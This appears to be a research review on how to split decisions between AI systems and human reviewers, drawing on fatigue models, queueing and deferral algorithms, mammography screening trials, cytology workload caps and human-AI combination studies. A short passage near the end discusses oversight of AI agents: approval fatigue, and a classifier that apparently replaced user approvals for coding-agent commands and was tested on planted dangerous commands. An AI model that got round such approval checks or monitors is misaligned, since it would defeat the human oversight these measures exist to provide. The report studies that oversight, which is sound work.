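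A formula with two parts links the count to the person's accuracy. Let n be the number of cases handled. With the settings of the paper's first example and a session of 200 cases, the formula is:

- up to 10 cases: accuracy = 0.9 + 0.1 × (n/10)²
- after that: accuracy = 0.7 + 0.3 / (1 + e^(0.1 × (n − 75)))

The reviewer warms up from 90% to almost 100% over the first ten cases, then declines towards 70%, fastest around the 75th case.

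| Cases handled | Accuracy at that point | Expected right answers so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 98% | 49.1 |
| 75 | 85% | 72.2 |
| 100 | 72% | 91.5 |
| 200 | 70% | 161.7 |

Suppose this reviewer is due to handle 100 cases and could be assigned an extra one halfway through, when accuracy is 98%. The machine has an 80% chance of getting the extra case right. A rule based only on current accuracy would send it to the reviewer. But the extra case moves every later case one step down the curve, slightly lowering the reviewer's accuracy on each. Going from 100 cases to 101 adds only 0.72 expected right answers to the reviewer's total, wherever in the session the extra case falls. The machine would add 0.80, so it should keep the case.

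An organisation using FALCON sets a minimum and maximum share of cases for the person. To leave about 40% of cases to the machine, for example, the researchers required the person's share to be between 55% and 65%. The software then learns a policy by trial and error in a simulation:

1. Draw a sequence of 100 or 200 images and a random fatigue curve.
2. Let the current policy choose the machine or the person for each image, and count the right answers.
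3. If the person got too many images, increase the penalty for sending them more. If the person got too few, increase the penalty for sending them so few.
4. Shift the policy a little towards the choices that turned out better than expected, and repeat.

The policy never learns which fatigue curve it faces, so it has to work reasonably well for a range of them.

The next table compares FALCON with the best of four earlier methods. The score is accuracy averaged over every division of work between machine and person. The last three rows reuse the everyday photographs with reviewers who tire at different rates, and no method was retrained for these reviewers.

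| Test | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Colon tissue | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Emotions in photographs | 63.3 | 64.4 |
| Mouse bone | 84.6 | 86.1 |
| Reviewer stays above 80% accuracy | 77.3 | 79.7 |
| Reviewer tires normally | 71.6 | 76.2 |
| Reviewer tires fast | 67.5 | 71.7 |

In the simulation, the reviewer's accuracy depends only on how many cases they have handled, so any 100 cases produce the same 91.5 right answers. These gains therefore don't show that FALCON picks better moments to use the reviewer. When two methods send the reviewer the same number of cases, the better one must gain in some other way, such as by choosing more carefully which cases to leave to the machine. Knowing the fatigue curve is more useful for deciding what share of cases to send, which FALCON takes as given.

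The paper also reports that when the reviewer stayed above 80%, dividing the work was no better than leaving all of it to one side. So in this benchmark, the case for dividing the work depends largely on the assumption that people tire.

### Do real reviewers follow the curve?

All of FALCON's reviewers are simulated. To check the curve against real people, the researchers used Helen Cowley and Alastair Gale's 1997 study of mammogram reading. In that study, the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, with no warm-up. The decline resembled FALCON's "normal" curves, and FALCON again beat the other methods when the simulated reviewer followed this decline.

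This shows that such a decline can happen, but the much larger breast-screening studies from England and Norway found only small changes in sensitivity over a session. Sensitivity can also fall because of a stricter threshold, and FALCON's single accuracy figure doesn't separate that from a loss of skill. In the first example, the error rate is 12 times as high at the 100th case as at the 50th, a far steeper rise than the radiology studies found on busy shifts.

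FALCON does not account for recovery during breaks. It also treats all cases as equally tiring, although the researchers acknowledge that harder ones are probably more tiring.

In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose estimating workload from the surroundings instead. Their example is a sailor who watches for cyberattacks on a submarine. The vessel already records its depth, recent manoeuvres and the number of other vessels it is tracking. The software would show the sailor fewer low-value alerts when these records suggest a heavy load, and more when outside communications are active, because a real attack is then more likely. Nobody has yet tested whether these records predict missed alerts.

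### Posts that do harm while they wait

Even a reviewer who never tires can only review one case at a time. In Lykouris and Weng's model of content moderation, the machine immediately keeps or removes each post, and a reviewer may reverse the decision later. A wrong decision does harm in every period until a reviewer reverses it or the post's lifetime ends, after which nobody views it. The machine decides using only the post's type, but the model assumes that a reviewer can tell exactly how harmful the post is and is never wrong.

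Suppose one post arrives every period and the reviewers finish one every two periods on average. The best possible policy gets half the posts reviewed immediately, which halves the harm the machine's mistakes would do without review. If the platform sends every post to reviewers, the queue grows until most posts expire before their turn. The reviewers work constantly, but at least two-thirds of the harm remains.

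Lykouris and Weng's rule, called BACID, sends a post to the queue if:

- β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected harm per period from relying on the machine's decision, ℓ is the post's lifetime in periods, and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β is 1/√(K × ℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime. A post therefore joins the queue only if its expected harm outweighs the delay it causes to others. When a reviewer is free, the software picks the type with the longest queue, weighted to favour types that are quicker to review.

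In one example, there are four types of post, each with a lifetime of 1,600 periods, so β is 1/80. A wrong decision either way does one unit of harm per period.

| Chance that the post is harmful | Expected harm per period without review | Send it if the number waiting is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 4 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 1 |

Unlike a fixed cut-off, BACID sends the 20% post to a person only when few similar posts are waiting.

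BACID's guarantee limits regret, the extra harm compared with an ideal benchmark that knows arrivals and staffing in advance. If posts stay visible four times as long, regret per post can quadruple when the machine decides everything or people review everything. With BACID, the upper limit on regret only about doubles, and Lykouris and Weng prove that no fixed, non-random rule can improve on that growth rate in general. In their simulations, BACID also did much better than rules that ignore congestion.

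### When the queue hides the machine's mistakes

BACID needs to know how harmful each type of post tends to be. If the platform has to learn this from reviews, the queue can stop it from learning. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which 50% of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but videos stay visible for only a ninety-sixth as long. Reviewing a text post always looks more worthwhile, so the text queue stays longer and no reviewer ever gets to a video. Because the machine has no data on videos, it leaves them all up.

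The remedy is a second queue that holds one post at a time, and reviewers always take that post first. A post enters this queue if the machine's estimates are still too uncertain to determine whether posts of that type should be kept or removed. This reserves a little of the reviewers' time for learning, even when reviewing another post would bring more immediate benefit.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, published in October 2026, studies the same difficulty with a language model that answers questions. The model answers each question 20 times, and the software tracks how many of the answers agree and how many questions are waiting for an expert, but the model's accuracy at each level of agreement is unknown. The software can estimate that accuracy only by sending questions to experts and waiting for the results, because an answer that goes straight to the user produces no feedback.

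The software should send a question if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the full cost of a review. That full cost includes the expert's time and the extra waiting that the question causes. In the main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, each waiting question costs 0.03 per round, and the experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. For the last question of the day, the cost of sending it when b questions are already waiting is then:

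- 0.25 + (0.03 / 0.35) × (b + 0.65)

With nobody waiting, this is 0.31, so the software should send a reviewer any question that the model has less than a 69% chance of getting right. With four waiting, the cut-off falls to 35%, and with seven it falls to 9%. Earlier in the day the cut-offs are no higher and usually lower, because a longer queue also delays questions that arrive later.

Estimating the model's accuracy by simply averaging past reviews can go badly wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time at some level of agreement, there is a 6% chance that the first three answers an expert checks will all be right. The estimate would then be 100%, and the software would stop sending such questions to experts, so no later review would reveal the mistake.

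The paper's method, KL-PBD, instead uses the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far. In a run of 100,000 questions, that accuracy is 1% after three right answers out of three, 50% after 20 out of 20, and 87% after 100 out of 100. The software therefore keeps sending reviewers the kinds of question it knows little about until it has good evidence, but sends fewer when the queue is long.

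Regret here is the extra loss compared with a policy that knows the model's accuracy from the start. In the worst case, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so having 100 times as many questions cuts the regret per question to about a tenth. The paper proves that no method can do much better.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. On the medical questions, agreement between answers did not reliably indicate correctness. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of two language models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A rule that used the agreement score without correcting it had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of the method. The score was more reliable on the mathematics problems, where the same rule did about as well as the basic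 KL-PBD. Allowing for the queue made a large difference when experts were slow, but none when they answered every question before the next one arrived.

No people took part. The "experts" gave the answers in the datasets, so they were always right. Both methods learn when to trust the machine, but neither can detect an unreliable reviewer.

### Testing reviewers while using them

Learning about reviewers involves a similar trade-off. Suppose analyst A is known to be 85% accurate, while B is new and equally likely to be 70% or 90% accurate. B's expected accuracy is only 80%, so a manager who always chooses the analyst with the highest expected accuracy would never try B.

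Giving B 50 test cases loses 2.5 right answers on average. A manager who then switches to B only if B gets at least 42 right will rarely choose the wrong analyst. There is a 50% chance that B is the better analyst, and if so, each later case is five percentage points more likely to be decided correctly. Allowing for occasional wrong choices, the gains make up for the loss after about 113 further cases. The test is clearly worthwhile if B is staying for a year, but not if B is leaving in a few days.

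Wu and colleagues, whose price rule for scarce reviewers assumes that everyone's skills are known, also have a version that learns them along the way. It estimates each decision-maker's accuracy on each kind of case from past results and keeps a running count, Q, of how far that person is ahead of their quota. After every case, Q rises by 1 for whoever got it, falls by each person's target share, and never goes below zero. The next case goes to whoever has the highest value of:

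- estimated chance of being right − 0.5 × Q

If A and B should each get half the cases and A takes the first, A's Q is then 0.5, which lowers A's next score by 25 points. B therefore gets the second case unless A's estimated advantage on it exceeds 25 points. Q is only used for bookkeeping, and no case actually waits.

Wu and colleagues compared two ways of using the accuracy estimates. The greedy version picks the reviewer with the highest estimate. Thompson sampling draws a plausible accuracy at random for each reviewer and picks the one with the highest draw. A reviewer with a short record has a wide range of plausible accuracies, so they sometimes get the highest draw and a chance to show how accurate they are.

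The two versions did about equally well. Wu and colleagues think this is because the quotas keep cases going to every reviewer, even when someone else looks like a better choice. A bank that divides work evenly may therefore get much of the testing it needs without planning for it. But the cases each reviewer gets aren't a random mix. If the software wrongly rates reviewer B as bad at spotting stolen identities, it may fill B's quota with other kinds of fraud, and the mistake could last a long time.

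In one test, 2,000 tissue images from one hospital were divided between two image classifiers trained at two other hospitals. When each classifier had to take half the images, the methods that learned while assigning them were wrong on about 23%. A benchmark with no quotas, which had learned from both classifiers' results on all the images beforehand, was wrong on 16%. Most of the difference comes from having to learn during the task, though the benchmark's error rate is optimistic because it was tested on the same images it learned from.

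When images or other cases are assigned in batches, very small batches make it hard to meet the quotas efficiently, while very large ones delay learning because the software receives no results until the whole batch is finished. Wu and colleagues found the fewest errors with intermediate batch sizes.

### Reviewers who come, go and change

Wu and colleagues assume that the same people are always available. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, allow the team to change from case to case and its members' skills to drift. The software learns only whether the option it chose was right, so if it sends a case to reviewer A, it gets no information about what reviewer B would have decided.

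The method deliberately tests alternatives. It usually picks the highest-scoring option, but with a certain probability it picks at random from all available options. In the main version, this probability is 50% for the first eight cases, 10% by the thousandth and 1% by the millionth. The method gives more weight to results from options it was unlikely to pick. If it had a 2% chance of picking B, for example, it gives B's result 50 times the normal weight to make up for the times it didn't pick B.

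The regret grows with the number of cases to the power of two-thirds, so with a thousand times as many cases, total regret is roughly a hundred times as large and regret per case is a tenth as large. Regret is measured against the best single rule chosen in hindsight. If skills change in ways that no single rule of the permitted kind can follow, there may still be many errors even when regret is low.

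Random testing would also be hard to defend in some jobs, because it can pick one of the machine's possible answers instead of a person. With three analysts and a choice between "accept" and "reject", two in five random picks would decide an application without any person or model judging it. By the thousandth application, that would still happen in 4% of cases. A bank could restrict the testing to the analysts, but the published guarantee doesn't cover that version.

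Dang and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 news articles in four categories. Each of three simulated experts was always right about two categories and guessed on the rest, and their specialities and availability changed during the test. The software kept finding experts who suited the article, and overall accuracy rose as the specialities shifted. The experiment's testing schedule and way of updating the scores differed from those in the proof, so it doesn't directly confirm the guarantee. In another test, with labels from real people, the method beat a simpler one based on the machine's confidence.

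### What no method combines

| Method | Reviewers' accuracy | Limit on their time | Feedback | Arrival of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | Rises, then falls with cases handled | Minimum and maximum share per session | Every answer known in training, no learning afterwards | One at a time in fixed sessions, with no waiting |
| Lykouris and Weng | Always right | Real queue, with staffing that can vary | Only on reviewed posts, after the wait | Random, at rates that can change |
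| *To Defer or Not to Defer?* | Always right | Real queue with a maximum length | Only on reviewed questions, after the wait | Random, at a steady rate |
| Wu and colleagues | Unknown, varies by case but not over time | Long-run share for each person | Immediate, only on the person chosen | One at a time or in batches, from a stable mix |
| Dang and colleagues | Unknown, can drift | Availability only, no quotas | Immediate, only on the option chosen | One at a time, in any order fixed in advance |

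None of the five covers a team of fallible people whose individual skills are unknown, whose accuracy depends on their workload, and whose results come back only after a case has waited in a queue. That describes most real review teams, including the bank's.

Dang and colleagues come closest to handling reviewers whose skills change, but their proof requires that the changes don't depend on how the software allocates alerts. It can cover an analyst whose accuracy drops on Friday afternoons, but not one whose accuracy drops because the software has just sent them 80 alerts.

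A method that assumes stable skill could badly overestimate such a person's accuracy. After 100 cases, the reviewer on FALCON's example curve has given about 91 or 92 right answers, so the software would estimate roughly 92% accuracy on the next case, when the true figure is 72%. Sending more cases to detect the drop would tire the reviewer further, and if fraud comes to light only weeks later, the evidence arrives long after the shift.

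Capping the number of cases per session would avoid part of this difficulty. On the same curve, a reviewer who stops at 50 cases never falls below 90%, so past results remain a fair guide to the next case. But the cap has to come before performance starts to fall steeply, and for most real jobs nobody knows when that happens, or whether it does.

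## What has happened when review work was capped, shared or triaged in practice?

The best field evidence comes from breast screening, where hospitals have used AI scores to cut the number of readings by a third or more without finding fewer cancers. The evidence for legal caps on workload is much weaker, and the evidence for the fraud and content-moderation methods described so far comes from simulations. It is also unclear whether triage reduces a reviewer's daily workload, because new cases can fill the time it saves.

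### The MASAI trial

Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although more than 99% of the women screened don't have breast cancer. In the English trial, reversing the order in which the second reader viewed the mammograms made no real difference. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a bigger change, using software to select which mammograms needed a second reader.

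Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, as Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10:

- At scores of 1 to 7, one radiologist read the mammogram.
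- At 8 or 9, one radiologist read it and could then switch on marks highlighting suspicious areas.
- At 10, two radiologists read it, also with marks.
- For the riskiest 1%, radiologists had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists saw the score from the start. A person still read every mammogram and made every decision to recall.

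| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer (false alarms) | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms.

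The last row was the trial's main test. Interval cancers are found after a normal screening and before the next one, so a method that misses more cancers should produce more of them. The trial aimed to rule out a rise of more than 20%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate 12% lower in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, which narrowly rules out a 20% rise. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as fewer missed cancers, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

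Sensitivity, here the share of all these cancers that screening found, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, a difference less likely to be due to chance. But the AI group had 420 cancers in total and the other group 355, although random assignment should have given both about the same number of women with cancer. Unless the gap is due to chance, the extra 65 were either cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening or cancers that would never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises the measured sensitivity, but finding the second kind only leads to needless treatment.

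Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade, which tends to grow slowly, but 21 belonged to subtypes with a poorer outlook. The AI group also had no more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts than the other group did. Those are the cancers doctors worry most about overtreating. If the extra cancers were mostly found early, the AI group should have fewer at the next screening.

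### Moving readers' time or showing them marks?

Almost all of the saving in readings came from the triage rule. One reading for each woman in the AI group, a second for the 3,800 with a score of 10 and the 368 whose mammograms the software failed to score, and two for each of the 2,023 meetings where two radiologists settled a difficult case add up to 61,257, within ten of the actual number. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, therefore treats the workload saving as a setting the operator chooses and does not average it across studies.

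Reassigning the second readers can't explain the extra cancers found, because every woman in the comparison group already had two readers. If anything, removing a reader should have reduced the number found. In the trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) cite an earlier estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

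The gain therefore probably came from what the radiologists knew when they read the mammograms. The marks could draw their attention to something they had overlooked. The scores could also change their decision threshold. Lång and colleagues designed the trial partly for this purpose, expecting radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when the score was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high. A radiologist reading alone may also have looked harder because nobody else would check.

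Results by score are available for the first 80,000 women, half of whom had AI-supported screening.

| Score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 (no marks) | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

All but six of the cancers were on mammograms for which marks were available, but radiologists also knew the scores of those mammograms, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of the scores. Doing so would take a new trial in which some radiologists see only one of the two. The scores of the 76 extra cancers are also unknown, because the software never scored the comparison group. Lång and colleagues planned to store the mammograms for reanalysis, which could provide the missing scores.

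The radiologists often overruled the software. Among the first 80,000 women, it put 490 in the extra-high-risk group, and radiologists recalled only 189 of them (39%), despite the instruction. Of those recalled, 136 had cancer. Automatic recall would have sent another 301 women for tests. This is better than one might have expected from the heart-sound experiment, though the software was also far more reliable than the failing system in that experiment. It is weaker evidence on the opposite mistake, passing a cancer because the software gave it a low score.

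The gain seems to have grown during the trial, from 20% more cancers in the first report to 29% in the full results. Hernström and colleagues suggest the radiologists learned to work with the software, but the change could also be due to chance. Most of the 16 radiologists were experienced, and all worked in one unit. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast-imaging specialist interviewed for Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), points out that the trial tested only one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

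### When nobody reads the easy cases

A Spanish trial went further and let the software pass low-risk examinations without any human reading. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compares standard reading with this AI strategy in the same 31,301 women. Under the AI strategy, readings fell by 64% and cancers found rose by 15%, but recalls also rose by 15%, which exceeded the trial's limit.

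*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* reports that detection and workload both rose when AI was used live as an additional reader in Britain. The study's triage savings of up to 44% come from modelling. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures for Denmark's national programme, which did not randomise women.

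| Programme | Role of the AI | Readers' workload | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | Chooses one reader or two, adds marks | −44% | 5.0 → 6.4 | +8%, could be chance |
| Spain | Passes low-risk cases unread, supports two readers on the rest | −64% | 6.3 → 7.3 | +15% |
| Denmark | Supports screen reading | −34% | 7.0 → 8.2 | −20% |
| Britain | Additional reader | +6% | Increased | +11% |

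The effect on recalls depends on more than the software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* attributes the differences mainly to where each programme set its threshold and how it settled disagreements. Similarly, a bank that bought a fraud model because of another bank's results couldn't be sure of matching them.

### Is the remaining work lighter?

Triage removes the easy cases first, so the remaining cases should be harder on average. The change was modest in MASAI because one radiologist still read each low-risk mammogram. Excluding the meetings, high-risk mammograms made up about 13% of readings in the AI group, compared with about 7% if two people had read every mammogram. But the high-risk mammograms had their own worklist, so a radiologist working through it saw cancer in about one in 14 women.

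The Spanish approach does more to change the mix of cases radiologists read. If examinations fell in proportion to readings, about one in 50 of the remaining women had a cancer that radiologists found, compared with one in 137 overall. If the remaining cases take twice as long to read as the ones removed, a 64% cut in readings saves only 47% of reading time. Lång and colleagues didn't measure reading time in MASAI. They estimated a saving of 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women by assuming 50 readings an hour, regardless of each woman's risk.

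Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, argue that normal scans help radiologists recalibrate and that a day of only complex scans may be stressful, though they offer no measurements of the stress. Such a day could also lower radiologists' pay where it depends on volume and ignores complexity. However, English and Norwegian radiologists became less willing to recall women as they worked through long runs of mostly normal mammograms, and a list with more cancers might counteract this.

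Even a large saving in reading time may free little of a radiologist's working week. For *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) collected staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres. Reading screening mammograms took about 9% of the radiologists' working time, and they estimated that replacing one of the two readers with AI would cut that to 4.5%. The estimate was not tested in a trial, and it assumes a generous one minute per reading, compared with a measured average of 41 seconds.

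Extra recalls could easily cancel the time radiologists save by dropping one reading. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recalled woman. Dropping one reading saves a minute per woman, so one extra recall for every 60 women would use up all the time saved. In Norway, that would raise the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9%. In MASAI, the 83 extra recalls would have taken about 83 hours, far less than the roughly 970 hours its radiologists saved at 50 readings an hour.

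Rising volume can also cancel out a saving in workload. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* (Bruls and Kwee, 2020) reports that on-call workload, measured as the number of scans weighted by their time and complexity, quadrupled at a large Dutch hospital between 2006 and 2020. This was mostly because doctors ordered more CT scans, and the hospital added no on-call radiologists. At that growth rate, about 10% a year, a one-off saving of 44% would be used up in six years. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* reports slower growth among American academic radiologists, whose billed workload rose by 60% from 2008 to 2020. At that rate, the same saving would last about 15 years.

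Neither figure shows that AI creates new work, since the growth had other causes. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that guidelines now recommend mammograms for more age groups, which adds to screening work. A health service may reasonably choose to screen more women rather than lighten radiologists' workloads, but then it shouldn't count on triage to reduce fatigue.

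Surveys don't settle whether using AI affects burnout among radiologists. Parikh and Lexa found two that tested the link directly, both from China. In a survey of 6,726 radiologists by Liu and co-authors, 40.9% of those who used AI had burnout, compared with 38.6% of those who didn't, and the association was stronger among those with heavy workloads. Fang and co-authors instead found less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer. Each survey questioned people at one point in time. Overloaded departments may be the most eager to buy AI, and radiologists who burn out may leave before they become long-term users, so either result could arise without AI affecting anyone's wellbeing.

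Evidence on time savings is no stronger. Parikh and Lexa cite a review of 48 studies of AI in medical imaging, in which two-thirds of the studies that measured time reported a saving. A pooled analysis of the comparable studies showed no significant effect. More than half of the 48 studies had actual or potential conflicts of interest.

### A legal limit on slides

A cap keeps added work from reaching the reviewer, wherever it comes from. The best-known legal cap applies to American cytology screeners, who examine cervical smears and other cell samples under a microscope. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, traces it to a November 1987 *Wall Street Journal* report on laboratories that encouraged screeners to rush, some by paying per case or setting quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

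Congress responded with a 1988 law, and the rules under it allow a screener to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. The limit is proportionally lower for shorter shifts, so someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50. This means screeners must average at least 4.8 minutes a slide, so the rule restricts pace as well as volume. If a screener exceeds the limit, the laboratory has to re-screen every slide from that day.

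Laboratories must also re-screen 10% of the cases a screener judged negative. A random tenth can reveal only about a tenth of the abnormalities the screener missed, so it protects few patients directly. Like blind re-review, it is mainly useful for measuring accuracy. The supervisor uses the results to set a personal limit for each screener, which may be below 100, and reviews that limit at least every six months.

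Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that the original limits, including the figure of 100, had no scientific backing. By her account, later studies found that screeners miss more as they examine more slides. That supports having a limit, but not setting it at 100 specifically. She suggested that a laboratory decide what sensitivity it wants and set the limit accordingly. If screeners reach that sensitivity only at 40 slides a day, the limit should be 40.

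Moriarty also credits the cap with much of the improvement in cytology since 1988. This is plausible, given the quotas it replaced, but remains one expert's judgement. The same law introduced re-screening and tests of screeners' competence, and laboratories later adopted better ways of preparing samples, automated devices and tests for the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Because the cap is national, there are no uncapped laboratories for comparison. California's stricter limit of 80 might allow a comparison, but Paxton cites no study that made one.

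The maximum tends to become the norm. The rules forbid laboratories from using 100 as a performance target, yet Robert Bredt, a regional commissioner in the College's accreditation programme, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had a personal limit set at the maximum. Bredt had never seen a laboratory catch one of its own screeners exceeding a limit, because most checked the daily total and overlooked the hours worked.

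Regulators had to decide how to count slides partly triaged by automated devices, which pick out the areas that look unusual. The screener examines only those areas unless something seems wrong, and then reviews the whole slide. Under the method regulators settled on in 2010, the quick review counts as half a slide, and a quick review followed by a full one counts as one and a half. A screener who never needs a full review can therefore do 200 slides in a day. If a fifth of the slides need one, the average slide counts as 0.7 and the limit falls to about 143. A bank could weight its alerts in the same way, so that analysts don't have to clear as many alerts when software has taken the easy ones.

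### Outside medicine

Fraud teams and content platforms also triage cases, but none of the fraud or moderation studies discussed earlier is a field evaluation like MASAI. The case for triage in both areas still rests largely on models and analogy with radiology.

Anthropic switched from user approvals to a classifier in Claude Code and published results. The classifier stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than human testers did, but the testers were working under the old approval system. The results therefore don't show whether people check more carefully when only a few decisions reach them, which is a main aim of triage. Anthropic could test this by randomly assigning testers to see all requests or only the doubtful ones, and planting the same dangerous commands in both groups.

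## Do overload and uneven expertise strengthen or weaken the case for human supervision?

Overload and uneven expertise weaken the case for having people check every decision, but strengthen the case for having well-chosen people check fewer, provided those reviewers make the decisions they check more accurate at their actual workload. Experiments suggest that reviewers often don't improve accuracy when the AI is better at the task than they are. Other reasons for involving a person don't depend on accuracy, and overload affects those differently.

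### Keeping people for the cases that matter

Amazon's security staff argue that human approval becomes less reliable when it is repetitive. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* (2026), written by three employees of Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns that requiring approval for every action by an AI agent may overwhelm reviewers. Approval then becomes "reflexive rather than deliberate", and liability shifts to people whom the organisation has set up to fail. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said that people do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one, according to the technology news site The Next Web.

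Neither statement includes error rates, and AWS sells automated controls of the kind it recommends. But the claim fits Anthropic's test with planted commands, in which people refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute described an incident in 2026 in which a human reviewer stopped a harmful change.

AWS still wants people to decide on actions with serious consequences, such as moving money or changing valuable data, while fixed technical limits restrict what the agent can do on its own. The organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened next. If the record is good, the organisation can move that type of action from approval beforehand to review afterwards, and later to full autonomy. If results get worse, it can require approval again.

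The argument for automating routine cases can be set out like this:

1. People who have to approve everything stop checking carefully.
2. Software can identify cases that it can safely decide alone.
3. Reviewers make the remaining decisions more accurate, at the workload they then have.
4. Organisations should therefore automate the routine cases and keep people for the rest.

Breast screening supports the second premise well, although the bank's software still accepts 42 frauds that nobody reviews. The third premise matters most, because if reviewers don't improve the decisions they see, giving them fewer cases will save money but won't justify keeping them.

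### Call screeners who overrode a faulty score

The best field evidence for the third premise comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. For some of the riskiest cases, it marked an investigation as mandatory, and staff then needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one.

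A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with staff decisions. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% for investigation if the score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. Their suspicions seem to have been justified, because social workers who visited the families opened a case in more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

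Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They closed 43% of the calls that the software had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 34% of all calls with that mark. Most of the wrongly marked families were still investigated.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could hear the caller's account, look up the original records and draw on experience from before the software arrived. The type of error probably helped too, because someone who opens a family's correct records can notice that the software misread them. The records alone may not reveal a poor prediction made from data the software read correctly.

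The study therefore shows that trained people with their own source of information can correct a machine. It doesn't show that they are more reliable at this when they have fewer cases, because the county automated none of the decisions and the researchers didn't measure workload. The researchers do cite earlier experiments in which time pressure and complex tasks seemed to make people rely too heavily on software.

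### Do people make AI more accurate?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses differences in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring systems can be compared.

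People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows the contrast well, because the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks:

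| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, uneven expertise matters a lot, because human review could improve the AI's decisions or make them worse depending on the reviewer's skill.

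These results may slightly understate what combinations can do, because each combination is compared with the better of two scores, which tends to be a little too high by chance. A larger limitation is that in over 95% of the human-AI systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so these systems tested having a person review every case. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

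Newer AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so errors by the agents may have affected the numbers.

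Combinations of people and AI did better in experiments that gave each a different part of the task. This supports dividing the work, but the researchers warn that those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

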